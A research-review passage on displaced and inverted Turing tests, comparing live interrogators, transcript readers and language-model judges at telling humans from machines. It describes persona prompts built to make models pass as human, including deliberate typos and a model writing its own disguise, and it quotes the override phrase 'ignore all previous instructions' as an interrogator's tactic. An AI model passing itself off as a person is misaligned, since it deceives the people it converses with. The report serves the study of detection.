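# Displaced and inverted Turing tests: transcript readers and language models as judges of who is human

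## What displaced and inverted Turing tests are

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a human from a machine by conversation alone. The judge is usually a person who types questions, reads the replies and gives a verdict. In a displaced Turing test, people who took no part in the conversation read it afterwards and decide whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. In an inverted Turing test, the judge is a machine.

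A central question in this research is whether automated judges spot machines better than people who talk to the machines. The best automated judges did so by 2026, but not in 2024 or 2025. Their performance depends heavily on which machine they are judging.

"Inverted" is the older of the two names. Stuart Watt, a cognitive scientist, introduced it in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, an article that later papers date to 1996. His doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people* (Watt, 1998), describes a test "in which a system replaces the human judge". He wanted to know whether a machine attributes minds to others as people do. The thesis also lists the article with "inverse" in its title, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) uses that variant for the same idea.

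The term "displaced" dates from 2024, when Rathi, Taylor, Bergen and Jones ran both displaced and inverted Turing tests. Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the experiment a year later, and explain in *Judging the Judges* (2025) that the reader is "displaced" in the sense of not being there to talk to the witness. Psychiatrists had already taken part in this kind of test in the early 1970s, when they read transcripts of interviews with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated one. They told the two apart about as well as they would have by guessing.

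Some writers call the inverted test a "reverse Turing test". Others use that phrase for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles (such as reading distorted letters) that websites use to screen out bots, or for games in which people try to pass as machines. This report covers neither, because a CAPTCHA involves no conversation and in the games the human is the impostor.

### The imitation game and its two modern forms

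In the game that Turing (1950) described in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and then has to say which is which. The man tries to make C answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help C. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, but the man can also claim to be the woman. The answers are typed so that C can't judge by voice. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether C would be wrong as often as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?"

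Modern experiments no longer use a man and a woman, but they still involve typed conversation and deception. Cameron Jones, a psychologist who has run several of them, told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models". The speaker being judged, who may be a human or a machine, is called the witness.

A paired test keeps the three participants in Turing's design, a judge and two witnesses. The judge knows that exactly one witness is human and has to pick which one. Papers usually call this the three-party test. Hager and colleagues took their transcripts from a live experiment in which the interrogator had five minutes and saw both conversations on a split screen.

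In a single-verdict test, or two-party test, the judge decides whether a single witness is human or AI. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each participant talk for five minutes with either a person or a program and then decide which it was. This is closer to what happens online, where people seldom have a known human to compare a stranger with. The result also depends more on the judge's temperament, because a trusting judge can call every witness human and a suspicious one can call every witness a machine, while a paired test allows neither.

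Both forms work with transcripts as well as live witnesses. Rathi and colleagues gave their readers one conversation at a time. Hager and colleagues gave automated judges two conversations, labelled A and B, and required them to name the one with the human witness.

### Live interrogators, transcript readers and model judges

Suppose an interrogator, Ana, starts by asking the witness what they had for breakfast. Nine seconds later the witness replies, "cold pizza lol dont judge". Ana finds this a little too neat, so she asks what was on it. The witness answers, "whatever my roommate left, pineapple i think." They continue for five minutes, and Ana decides the witness is a person.

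Ana is a live interrogator. She chose breakfast as the subject, and she could press on an answer that bothered her. She also saw the nine seconds go by, though this may help her less than it seems to, because experimenters can imitate human timing. Rathi and colleagues delayed each of their machine's messages in proportion to its length, to imitate a person typing.

The next day Ben reads the exchange as a transcript reader, the judge in a displaced test. He can read every word, but Ana chose the questions. He might have preferred to ask about the weather outside the witness's window, but he can't. His copy also leaves out the response times. Rathi and colleagues add a psychological handicap, which is that people may pay less attention to something they watch than to something they take part in.

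A third copy goes to a language model, which is told to say whether the witness is a human or an AI. This is the model judge of an inverted test. It receives the same transcript as Ben and, like him, does not question the witness. In the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, the model received the same instructions as the human readers, plus a request to answer in a fixed format. Each human reader judged 50 transcripts, but the researchers gave each transcript to a separate instance of the model, so it carried nothing over from one verdict to the next.

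An inverted test can let the machine ask questions. Watt described a system that replaces the judge in an interactive test, and Hager and colleagues list interactive inverted tests as future work. So far, though, studies have run inverted tests as displaced tests, with a machine reading the transcripts.

Ben and the model work from identical evidence, so any difference in their accuracy must come from how they interpret it. Ana and Ben are both people, so a gap between them points to the value of taking part in the conversation, provided that they come from similar populations. (In the 2024 experiment they did not, which was one reason for repeating it.) Comparing Ana with the model changes both the type of judge and the ability to ask questions. A model that beats her has made up for not being able to ask anything, while a model that loses to her may be a poor judge or may only have lacked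 the chance to ask a better question.

Other programs can replace the language model as judge. A statistical detector classifies text by measurable patterns, such as how predictable each word is to a language model. Very predictable text suggests a machine. The detector doesn't need to assess what a person would plausibly say, but it classifies the same transcripts, so its verdicts can be compared with those of the other judges.

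### Why a conversation is harder to classify than an essay

Most research on detecting machine-written text deals with single pieces, such as essays or news articles, and the detector has to identify who or what wrote the whole text. According to Hager and colleagues, conversation differs in having several speakers, meaning that depends on context, short turns and colloquial language.

The breakfast exchange shows how each of these makes judging harder. "cold pizza lol dont judge" is only five words long, whereas an essay has hundreds of words by one author, enough to show habits of vocabulary and rhythm. The missing apostrophe and the "lol" do not help much either, because they are easy to produce on purpose. Experimenters often give a model witness a persona prompt, a set of instructions that specifies a human character and a casual writing style. Rathi and colleagues used one that included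 an instruction to make spelling and grammar errors.

Some of the evidence is in how a reply relates to the question before it. Whether "whatever my roommate left" sounds human depends on its being an answer to a question about toppings, and a judge who saw only that line would have almost nothing to go on. But Ana wrote the question, and she is human whether or not the witness is, so a judge that weighs all the text is partly judging the wrong speaker. To address this, Hager and colleagues told their language models to ignore the interrogator's turns and concentrate on the witness's.

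### Pass rate, accuracy and chance

In a single-verdict test with ten conversations, five with a human witness and five with a machine, the judge might say "human" for four of the five humans and two of the five machines.

A witness's pass rate is the share of verdicts in which judges call that witness human. Here the machine's pass rate is two in five, or 40%, and the humans' is 80%. Human witnesses in these experiments do not reach 100%, because judges who expect some witnesses to be machines mistake some people for machines.

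A judge's accuracy is the share of their verdicts that are correct. This judge was right about four humans and three machines, which is seven out of ten, or 70%.

Chance is the average score a judge would get by guessing. A judge who tossed a coin for every verdict would average five right out of ten, so chance is 50%. But a coin-tosser gets seven or more out of ten right about once in every six attempts, so 70% on ten conversations is weak evidence of skill. The same 70% on a thousand conversations would be overwhelming evidence, because coin-tossing almost never gives a score that far from half over so many tries.

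Accuracy also depends on the mix of witnesses. A judge who says "human" every time scores 50% on the ten conversations above, but would score 80% if eight of the witnesses were human and two were machines. The pass rates show that this judge doesn't distinguish between them, because humans and machines both pass 100% of the time.

The arithmetic is simpler in a paired test because accuracy and the machine's pass rate always add up to 100%. If the judge picks the human in seven pairs out of ten, accuracy is 70% and the pass rate is 30%. Chance is again 50%. A judge who scores well below that has a consistent preference for the machine and isn't just guessing.

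The definition of passing is less settled. Rathi and colleagues say that a machine passes when judges do no better than chance at identifying it. One could also require the machine to match the pass rate of human witnesses, which is harder when that rate is above 50%. Jones and Bergen reported a pass rate of 54% for OpenAI's model GPT-4 and 67% for people, so GPT-4 met the first standard but not the second. Turing instead compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, who might not do it well.

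Accuracy can also be low because the judges were not paying attention. Experimenters check for this by including ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that turns the user's words into questions. If judges recognise ELIZA as a machine but still mistake a modern model for a person, inattention is unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

### Who needs the answer

Rathi and colleagues point out that far more people read exchanges on public forums than join them. A program that poses as a person in a comment thread has one or two partners and perhaps thousands of onlookers. Some schemes target the onlookers. Astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support for a cause or product, relies on them believing that the accounts they see belong to real people. Benjamin Bergen, a co-author of several of these studies, told UC San Diego that plenty of people would like to use bots to win votes or get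 social security numbers. The displaced test measures how well onlookers can protect themselves. If they do much worse than live interrogators, a suspicious reader would be better off joining the conversation and asking a question.

A platform with millions of conversations to check cannot have a person read each one, let alone interview every account. It needs a program that reads existing conversations, as the judge does in an inverted test. Hager and colleagues also see a use for such judgement in AI agents that act on people's behalf, since an agent that negotiates or shares information may need to know whether the other party is a person.

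The tests differ from these uses in one respect. Ana knew that her witness might be a machine and chose her questions accordingly so, as Hager and colleagues warn, her transcript may contain more evidence than a conversation between strangers who suspect nothing.

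## Choosing transcripts from live Turing tests

The displaced and inverted tests of 2024, 2025 and 2026 used transcripts from three live Turing tests run by Jones, Bergen and their colleagues. In each live test, the interrogator typed the first message and the conversation lasted at most five minutes. The live tests differed in who took part and which machines they talked to, which both affect how hard the transcripts are to judge.

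### Three live experiments

The oldest transcripts come from a website where anyone could play. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports on 1,979 unpaid players recruited through social media. Each game was a single-verdict test in which the witness was another player, ELIZA, or one of 45 model witnesses. Each model witness was GPT-4 or its predecessor, GPT-3.5, with a set of instructions.

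The players completed 6,845 games, of which the researchers analysed 4,730. In nearly all the others, the interrogator had met a machine three times in a row, often because nobody else was online. Feedback suggested that these players had begun to assume every witness was a machine. In the analysed games, human witnesses passed 66% of the time, the best GPT-4 witness 49.7% and ELIZA 22%. Some human witnesses imitated a machine for fun, so the human pass rate may be lower than if everyone had tried to pass.

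The 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues used a more controlled live test, which ran at the same time as their displaced one. For course credit, 111 undergraduates at UC San Diego played 616 single-verdict games, 395 with a machine and 221 with a person. The machines were ELIZA and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which played under nine prompts. Interrogators gave the right verdict in 64% of games (71% with human witnesses and 60% with machines). The best GPT-4o witness passed in 77% of its games, more often than the humans did. Jones and Bergen reported this in 2025, when they published the live results with Rathi and Taylor at FAccT, a computing conference.

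The newest transcripts come from a paired test in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The paper covers 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes.

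Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had a persona prompt. They picked Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, with the same kind of prompt, 56% of the time. Undergraduates picked LLaMA in 45% of its games, and Prolific workers in 65%. Based on the published counts, interrogators correctly identified the human in about 53% of all 1,023 games.

### What a persona prompt does

Jones and Bergen ran GPT-4.5 and LLaMA both with and without a persona. Both prompts included an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, the rules of the game, and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36% and LLaMA's from 56% to 38%.

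Part of the effect comes from suppressing an AI assistant's habits. By default, a chatbot tends to write at length, spell correctly and give the right answer. A persona prompt can include instructions to keep replies short, make mistakes and show gaps in knowledge. The gaps matter because interrogators in the paired test were unusually accurate when they based their verdict on what a witness did not know.

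In the public test, Jones and Bergen varied how many spelling and grammar errors they told the models to make. One GPT-4 witness passed in 50% of games when told to make some errors and in 35% when told to make few. But a sloppier style didn't always help. The best prompt in that test was a lightly edited version of another, with an instruction to be less informal, and it passed in 50% of games compared with 39% for the original. The researchers often found it hard to tell why one prompt worked and a similar one didn't.

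The same prompt can also do much better with another model and other judges. When the undergraduate test reused the best prompt from the public test, GPT-4o achieved the 77% pass rate. A tester choosing transcripts therefore has to record the prompt as well as the model, because GPT-4.5 won from about a third to nearly three quarters of its games, depending on the prompt.

Bergen suggested in Newswav's *AI can finally pass the Turing test better than a human* that models can appear human but are less good at working out how to do so. A Finnish experiment casts some doubt on the second claim for newer models. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the participants' description of the test and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to roughly match the length of the human's answers. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified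 the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. That is close to chance, but 36 verdicts are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The length instruction also removed a clue that the model would otherwise have had to hide without help.

### Deciding which conversations to keep

Live tests rarely have equal numbers of human and machine witnesses. The witness was a machine in 83% of the analysed games in the public test and 64% in the undergraduate test. An interrogator in the undergraduate test who always answered "AI" would have matched the real interrogators' overall accuracy without recognising any humans. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing equal numbers of human and machine transcripts or, as Hager and colleagues did for Inverse Turing Bench, by keeping the transcripts in pairs.

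The choice of machines matters too. The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine in the paired test and how many of its games Hager and colleagues included in their benchmark.

| Machine witness | Live games | Picked as the human | Pairs in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 73% | 135 |
| LLaMA with persona | 247 | 56% | 136 |
| LLaMA without persona | 123 | 38% | 75 |
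| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 36% | 70 |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 61 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 21% | 80 |

The same interrogators would have a live accuracy of 27% if a tester used only the games with persona-prompted GPT-4.5, and 77% with only the ELIZA games. Witnesses with a persona account for 271 of the 557 benchmark pairs (49%), so a judge's overall score on the benchmark averages over two very different tasks.

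A random sample of transcripts can still be unbalanced if some witnesses played more games than others in the live test. In the public test, software sent players more often to the machines that were doing well. The best GPT-4 witness played 855 games, while one GPT-3.5 witness played 21. A random sample of those games would over-represent the more convincing machines.

A tester also knows how each live game ended and could choose transcripts accordingly. Games in which a machine fooled its interrogator would be good hard cases, but they would be useless for comparing readers with live interrogators, because live accuracy on them is zero by construction. Some of those interrogators were probably careless or unlucky, so a new judge could get some cases right without being any better. Taking equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts is less extreme but still fixes live accuracy at 50%. Rathi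 and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing each reader's transcripts at random, regardless of the live verdict.

Most sets include some ELIZA transcripts as a check on attention. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fooled interrogators in more than a fifth of its games in both the public and the paired test, so even an attentive judge can miss it now and then. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is partly because it lacks the wordiness and helpfulness that people expect of a language model. Some players thought it was too bad to be a current AI. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA in the paired test, so a modern model with minimal instructions could provide a similar check.

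Very short conversations give a judge little evidence, and in the public test 32% of games lasted less than two minutes. Hager and colleagues kept only dialogues of "length 50 or more". They do not give the unit, but it is presumably words, since the median conversation in the paired test had only eight messages. If this filter accounts for all the missing pairs, it removed almost half of the 1,023 games and changed the mix of witnesses, keeping 64% of the GPT-4o games but only 46% of the ELIZA games.

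Abusive conversations need less attention because a content filter in the public test had already blocked abusive messages. A tester who also removes every crude exchange may lose useful evidence. In the paired test, Prolific workers were more likely than undergraduates to ask witnesses to say something taboo, and a model's refusal or awkward attempt to comply could help a judge who reads the conversation later.

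### What length does to accuracy

The studies have not found that judges do better with longer transcripts, even though these contain more evidence. In the 2024 experiment by Rathi, Taylor, Bergen and Jones, human readers were less accurate on longer transcripts, while length made no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o was less accurate on longer transcripts (p = 0.029).

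Hager and colleagues grouped the transcripts in the 2026 benchmark by length and found that accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with length for any of their best judges. Across the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranged from about 72% to 88% accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 59% to 86%, and GPTZero, a commercial statistical detector, from 79% to 100%. The live interrogators stayed close to chance in most groups. Hager and colleagues warn that the longest groups contain few examples and that the groups may differ in their witnesses as well as in length.

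Early endings could explain why longer transcripts are sometimes harder to judge. In all three live tests, the interrogator could stop before time ran out. Suppose Ana's witness gives itself away in its second reply. She has no reason to continue, so the transcript is short and easy to judge. If she is still unsure, she will use the whole five minutes. Ben, who reads the transcripts, would then do worse on the long ones even if every extra message helped him a little.

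If early endings were the whole explanation, live interrogators should also do worse in longer games. In the paired test, they did worse in longer games with ELIZA (p = 0.04) but better with LLaMA (p = 0.01). Across all witnesses, Jones and Bergen found a small positive relationship between game length and accuracy that could easily have been chance (p = 0.17). Early endings may well matter for an obvious machine like ELIZA, but they don't explain the LLaMA result.

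The 2024 finding also does not fit very well with the explanation that long transcripts are harder in themselves, because GPT-4 should then have had trouble with them as well as the human readers. This is only weak evidence, however, because a judge that does badly on short transcripts cannot do much worse on long ones.

The mix of witnesses could also make transcript length appear to affect accuracy. GPT-4o strongly tended to answer "human", so it would make more mistakes in any group of transcripts with more machines. If the machines' games ran longer, its accuracy would fall with length even if length itself had no effect. Length may also have a real effect. Hager and colleagues point out that extra turns let a witness adapt and show more behaviour consistent with its persona, which could make a machine more convincing.

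In a further paired test, Jones and Bergen raised the limit to 15 minutes and did not let interrogators stop early, so the length of the transcripts did not depend on the interrogator's patience. The 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Across all their tests, Jones and Bergen count three systems with a win rate of at least 50%, and GPT-5, which played only the longer games, must be one of them. Even with the extra time, interrogators did not reliably identify it. A displaced test with these transcripts could show whether more conversation still doesn't help readers when interrogators can't end easy games early.

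Games in the Finnish experiment by Segersven and Henttonen lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and the judges' accuracy was still near chance. The conversations were shorter than these times suggest, because each participant had to question two witnesses while also answering someone else's questions. The median judge completed only five rounds of question and answer.

### Why a suspicious interrogator helps later judges

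Ana wants questions that a person and a program would answer differently. She might type a string of random letters, or tell the witness to ignore all previous instructions. A person would probably be puzzled, while a model might try to interpret the letters or obey the instruction, and anyone reading the transcript later could use the reply as evidence. By contrast, someone who asks a stranger about a second-hand bicycle wants to know its price and whether it is still for sale, and a person and a program could give the same answers.

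Interrogators in the paired test were most accurate when they used tactics like these, although few tried them. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who thought of these tactics may have been better interrogators anyway. The undergraduates, for instance, asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific workers, but they were also more accurate with nearly every other strategy. In the public test, using a language other than English was among the approaches most associated with correct verdicts.

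The Finnish results point the same way. When judges relied on what they knew or assumed about the abilities of language models, they were right more often than wrong. Judges relied on this in only 24 of 178 rounds, so the advantage could be due to chance. Judges who went by slang, grammar or typing errors did significantly worse, and were wrong more often than right.

An interrogator's suspicions can also appear in the transcript. In the public test, games in which the interrogator accused the witness of being a bot tended to end in a correct verdict. Jones and Bergen doubt that the accusation itself helped much. More likely, the interrogator had already noticed something odd. But Ben can read the accusation and become suspicious, even if he would have missed the odd reply himself. Telling a model judge to ignore the interrogator's messages removes only some of this help, because the witness's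 denial remains in the transcript.

The advantage over ordinary chat may be smaller than this suggests, because many interrogators asked ordinary questions. In the paired test, 61% of games included small talk about the witness's day or personal details, while only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about such experiences that they can easily imitate an answer.

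The machines in these tests were also instructed to pass as human, and many had a carefully chosen persona. A program in a comment thread may be much less well disguised, and so easier to recognise. If a machine is equally well disguised, judges will probably be less accurate on ordinary chat than on Turing-test transcripts. A tester could estimate the difference by separately scoring the conversations that contain only small talk.

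## Having people judge the transcripts

Researchers at UC San Diego have twice compared transcript readers with live interrogators on the same conversations. In 2024, the readers' accuracy was slightly below chance. In 2025, it was within four percentage points of the interrogators' accuracy. The second experiment is the better test of how much accuracy a judge loses by not taking part, but it was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

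### The 2024 experiment

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, took 500 transcripts from the public test, which anyone could play online. They recruited 109 students and gave each a random 50 transcripts, so that about ten people read each conversation. They told the students that the investigator was always human and that the witness was either a human or an AI. After a practice round, the students gave a verdict on each transcript.

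The readers were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the people who had held the conversations.

Readers judged the human witnesses to be human in 58.2% of verdicts, and the best GPT-4 witness in 78%. Guessing would have produced the same rate for both, so readers could tell that the two differed but drew the wrong conclusion about which was the person. Live interrogators in the public test as a whole had ranked them the other way round, judging humans to be human in about two thirds of games and the best GPT-4 witness in about half.

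In two places in the preprint, Rathi and colleagues also give 58.2% as the readers' overall accuracy, and Rathi (2025) repeated this at a conference in January 2025, in slides for *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*. This looks like a mix-up with the human pass rate. When Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2025) published the paper at GenAIDetect, a workshop on detecting machine-generated content, they wrote in the abstract that AI and displaced human judges had "below chance accuracy overall", which fits 48.6% but not 58.2%. The follow-up paper confirms the lower figure, since Rathi and colleagues give the earlier gap between live interrogators and readers as 16.2 points, the difference between 64.8% and 48.6%. The wrong figure would make readers better than chance and shrink the gap to 6.6 points.

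### Why the 2025 experiment is a better test

The 2024 readers were students, whereas the live interrogators were volunteers. People who seek out a game about spotting machines may be keener on it, or better at it, than students taking part in a study. The 16-point gap could therefore reflect differences between the two groups as well as the readers' inability to ask questions.

For the 2025 experiment, Rathi and colleagues drew both groups from the same population of undergraduates. They ran half the live games, then half the reading sessions, then the other half of each. If they had run all the live games first, the readers would have been students from later in the year, perhaps with more experience of chatbots.

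Fifty readers each judged 50 conversations chosen at random from the 616, which produced 2,500 verdicts, about four per conversation. Readers also gave their confidence and a reason, as the interrogators had.

| | Live interrogators | Transcript readers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all witnesses | 64% | 60% |
| Accuracy, human witnesses | 71% | 73% |
| Accuracy, machine witnesses | 60% | 53% |
| Pass rate of the best GPT-4o witness | 77% | 84% |

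The four-point difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.387). If people who read the transcripts judged as accurately as people who took part, a gap at least this large would appear in almost four out of ten experiments.

Readers judged the best GPT-4o witness, which had an informal persona, to be human 84% of the time, significantly more often than they did the real humans (73%), although the researchers only decided to test this comparison after the main analysis. Inattention doesn't explain the result, because the same readers recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time. They also judged GPT-4o to be human less often when it had other instructions, 64% of the time with a sarcastic, moody persona and 30% when it was told only to persuade the interrogator that it was human.

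### What a four-point gap leaves open

Rathi and colleagues conclude at one point that interactive judges "performed no better than displaced ones". Their data do not support so strong a claim. The experiment found no significant difference between the two groups, but a small experiment can miss a difference that exists.

The published test statistic (z = 0.866) implies a rough 95% range for the gap, from live interrogators being about 12 points more accurate than readers to their being about 5 points less accurate. So a loss of accuracy as large as the 16 points of 2024 looks unlikely for these students and these transcripts, but a loss of 8 or 10 points would fit the data quite well.

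The range is wide for 2,500 verdicts because they came from only 50 people, and one reader who trusts everybody can make the same mistake dozens of times. Adding readers would narrow the range faster than giving each reader more transcripts.

The overall figure also combines different results for the two kinds of witness. Readers did two points better than interrogators with humans and seven points worse with machines, so they were slightly more inclined to judge a witness human. About two thirds of the games had a machine witness, which widened the overall gap. With equal numbers of humans and machines, it would have been about two and a half points. The seven-point gap is more relevant to whether onlookers will notice a bot in a comment thread, but the researchers did not report a separate test of whether it could be due to chance.

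The two roles also differed in ways that have little to do with asking questions. Interrogators judged only a few witnesses and sometimes played the human witness between games. Readers judged 50 transcripts, which gave them more practice but may also have bored them. The advantage of taking part is less than four points if boredom made the readers worse, and more if practice made them better.

Readers' accuracy rose from 48.6% in the first experiment to 60% in the second, while live interrogators' accuracy barely changed (64.8% and 64%). Rathi and colleagues suggest that people from the same population have similar ideas about how humans and machines behave. A student who reads another student's conversation may have wanted to ask much the same questions, and so can learn more from the answers. This is plausible, and readers did agree with interrogators more often in the second experiment,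 but the machines had also changed. GPT-4o had replaced GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the researchers deliberately used four witnesses more often, including ELIZA. An easier mix of machines would have helped the readers, but it should also have helped the interrogators, unless the students were weaker interrogators than the volunteers, which nobody has tested. Giving the same transcripts to both students and volunteers could separate these explanations.

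### Why asking questions should help, and why it may not

Turing thought questioning was important. He compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student "really understands something" or has learnt it by rote. An examiner who suspects rote learning can ask a follow-up question that the student has not prepared for. Someone who reads a record of the examination has to rely on the questions the examiner asked.

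Rathi and colleagues list three advantages of the live interrogator, who can choose the questions, engage more closely and see response times. Seeing response times probably helped little in this experiment because the model's messages were artificially delayed.

The other two should have helped, and there are several possible reasons why they helped so little. One is that interrogators did not know what to ask. If Ana asks a witness about its day, she gets a reply she could just as easily have read in someone else's transcript. She has an advantage over Ben, the reader, only when an answer makes her suspicious and she thinks of a follow-up that would settle the question. Small talk was the most common approach in the later paired test, so most interrogators may never have reached that point.

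Interrogators may also look for the wrong thing in the answers, in which case being free to ask more questions helps them little. In the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen found that judges did worst when they went by the witness's language, which was also their most popular strategy and pulled their overall performance below chance.

Another possibility is that the models are now good enough to leave little for a questioner to find. Training should improve interrogators and widen their lead over untrained readers if the problem is a lack of skill, but it would achieve nothing if the models leave no traces within five minutes. The success of unusual tactics in the paired test somewhat supports the lack-of-skill explanation, unless only the better interrogators thought of them.

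A judge in a displaced test, like Ben, can't choose the questions but still reads the answers to any good ones the interrogator asked. A small gap therefore doesn't show that questions are useless.

Taking part in a conversation without interrogating anyone seems to offer little protection against mistaking an AI for a human. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked on a task in groups of three by text chat and then said which of their teammates were AI. Excluding "not sure" answers, they called 62% of the AI teammates human and 67% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Unlike transcript readers, they had taken part in the conversations, but they hadn't been trying to expose anybody. The study shows that taking part is not enough, but it can't show whether it helps a little, because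 there were no transcript readers for comparison.

### Practice, knowledge and hints

A reader who judges 50 transcripts might get better at it. Accuracy rose over the trials in the 2024 experiment (p = 0.041) but not in the 2025 experiment.

Readers in 2025 were not told whether they were right, but they could in principle still have learned. Many of the machine's conversations come from a single prompt, so an attentive reader might notice that several supposedly different people have the same sense of humour. But a p-value of 0.041 is only just below the usual threshold, and the second experiment had fewer than half as many readers, so it could easily have missed a small improvement. Neither result suggests that people become good at judging transcripts just by reading more of them.

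After the main task, Rathi and colleagues asked their 50 readers how much they knew about language models, how often they used them, how they felt about them and how intelligent they thought the models were. None of the answers predicted the readers' accuracy, and neither did their own estimates of it.

With only 50 readers, the experiment could have detected a strong relationship but not a weak one. Undergraduates at one university may also be too alike in their experience of chatbots for differences to show, and people are often poor judges of how much they know. Experience may matter more when machines are easier to tell from humans. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test with recorded speech in which no system came close to passing. The participants most familiar with AI were 78.8% accurate, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar.

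Telling readers what to look for has had a larger effect than general knowledge. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) showed 50 psychology undergraduates 20 dialogues between a doctor and a patient. A person played the patient in ten of them, and GPT-4o answered the same questions from the doctor in the other ten. Half of the students also received a short written hint that the machine's answers were more formal and structured, sometimes longer, and without repeated words or fillers like "um" and "ah".

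Students were 55% accurate without the hint and 68% accurate with it. Nearly all of the reliable improvement was in spotting the machine, which students did 32% of the time without the hint and 52% of the time with it. The smaller gain with human patients could have been due to chance.

The hint worked because the researchers had already analysed how this particular machine differed from these particular people. GPT-4o was playing a patient, and its instructions focused on the facts of the case. A persona prompt that made it hesitate and repeat itself would remove much of what the hint described. The hint could then mislead readers, because those looking for formality would be more easily fooled by a machine that wrote informally. Roughly the same thing happened to the Finnish judges who relied on slang and typing errors. A hint is therefore useful against a known machine with a known style,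 but it needs updating when either changes.

### Expert readers

Most of these readers were students with no special training in conversation. Therapists listen to people for a living and might notice when a reply lacks real understanding. Kuhail, Alturki and colleagues (2024) tested this with 63 therapists in *Human-Human vs Human-AI Therapy*. According to Peacock's *AI or Therapist*, the group included psychologists, counsellors and psychiatrists. The therapists read transcripts from the early part of therapy, in which a client explores a problem. In some the client was talking to a human therapist, and in others to Pi, a chatbot designed for supportive conversation.

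The therapists identified the source correctly 53.9% of the time, no better than chance. On average, they also rated the transcripts with Pi higher in quality, so a therapist who took good technique as a sign of a human therapist would have been misled.

The second expert study had only two readers, but each judged far more transcripts. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, studied motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the therapist draws out a client's own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. They made three versions of each of 96 practice conversations. A psychiatrist wrote the therapist's lines in one version, and Google's models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 wrote them in the other two. Two addiction psychiatrists then read all 288 transcripts in random order and guessed whether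 each therapist was human.

The two psychiatrists were right 56% of the time. The researchers had told them to expect an AI in two thirds of the transcripts, so they would have scored 67% by answering "AI" every time. That comparison is a little harsh, since a reader who is trying to tell the transcripts apart wouldn't give the same answer every time. A fairer measure is d-prime, which shows how well a judge separates two categories regardless of which answer the judge prefers, with zero meaning no separation. The psychiatrists' values were 0.17 for Gemini and 0.25 for Gemma, equivalent to about 53% and 55% accuracy on an equal mix of humans and machines. That is close to the figure for the 63 therapists. The two psychiatrists agreed with each other hardly more often than two people guessing independently would have.

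The client's lines were the same in all three versions, so in the AI versions they were really replies to a different therapist. This made the task easier, because an alert reader might have noticed that some replies did not quite fit. The way the human lines were written made it harder. The psychiatrist had unlimited time and was trying to follow the textbook technique as closely as possible, so she may have sounded more like a language model than a therapist does in a real session.

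Transcripts of real sessions would probably have been much easier to judge. Jha and colleagues also had models rewrite the therapist's part in 34 recorded sessions with patients, but did not use these transcripts in the guessing experiment. The human therapist's typical turn was seven words long, and often little more than "Okay." Gemini's was 27 words, and the other two models' were about 45. Anyone who had seen a few of each could have judged by length alone, with no clinical training.

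Expertise in therapy may be the wrong kind for this task. Clinicians know how people talk when they are in distress, but they may not know how a language model writes when it plays a therapist. The psychiatrists who failed to distinguish PARRY from real patients in the 1970s were in a similar position. In the two recent studies, the clients were also there to talk about their problems rather than to interrogate a machine, so the experts had no trick questions or accusations to help them. Their scores can't show whether clinicians would read a Turing-test transcript better than students do. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same transcripts.

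## Asking a language model for the verdict

In the inverted tests of 2024 and 2025, language models judged transcripts less accurately than the people who had held the conversations. In 2026, the best models beat live interrogators by more than 20 percentage points, but mainly by recognising machines that had only minimal instructions. When the machine had a persona prompt, the best model was right 59% of the time.

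### How to put the question

The simplest method is to ask a model for a verdict on one witness, as Rathi and colleagues did with GPT-4o in 2025. The model's output also included a confidence level and a reason. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. At that setting, repeating the question should produce much the same answer.

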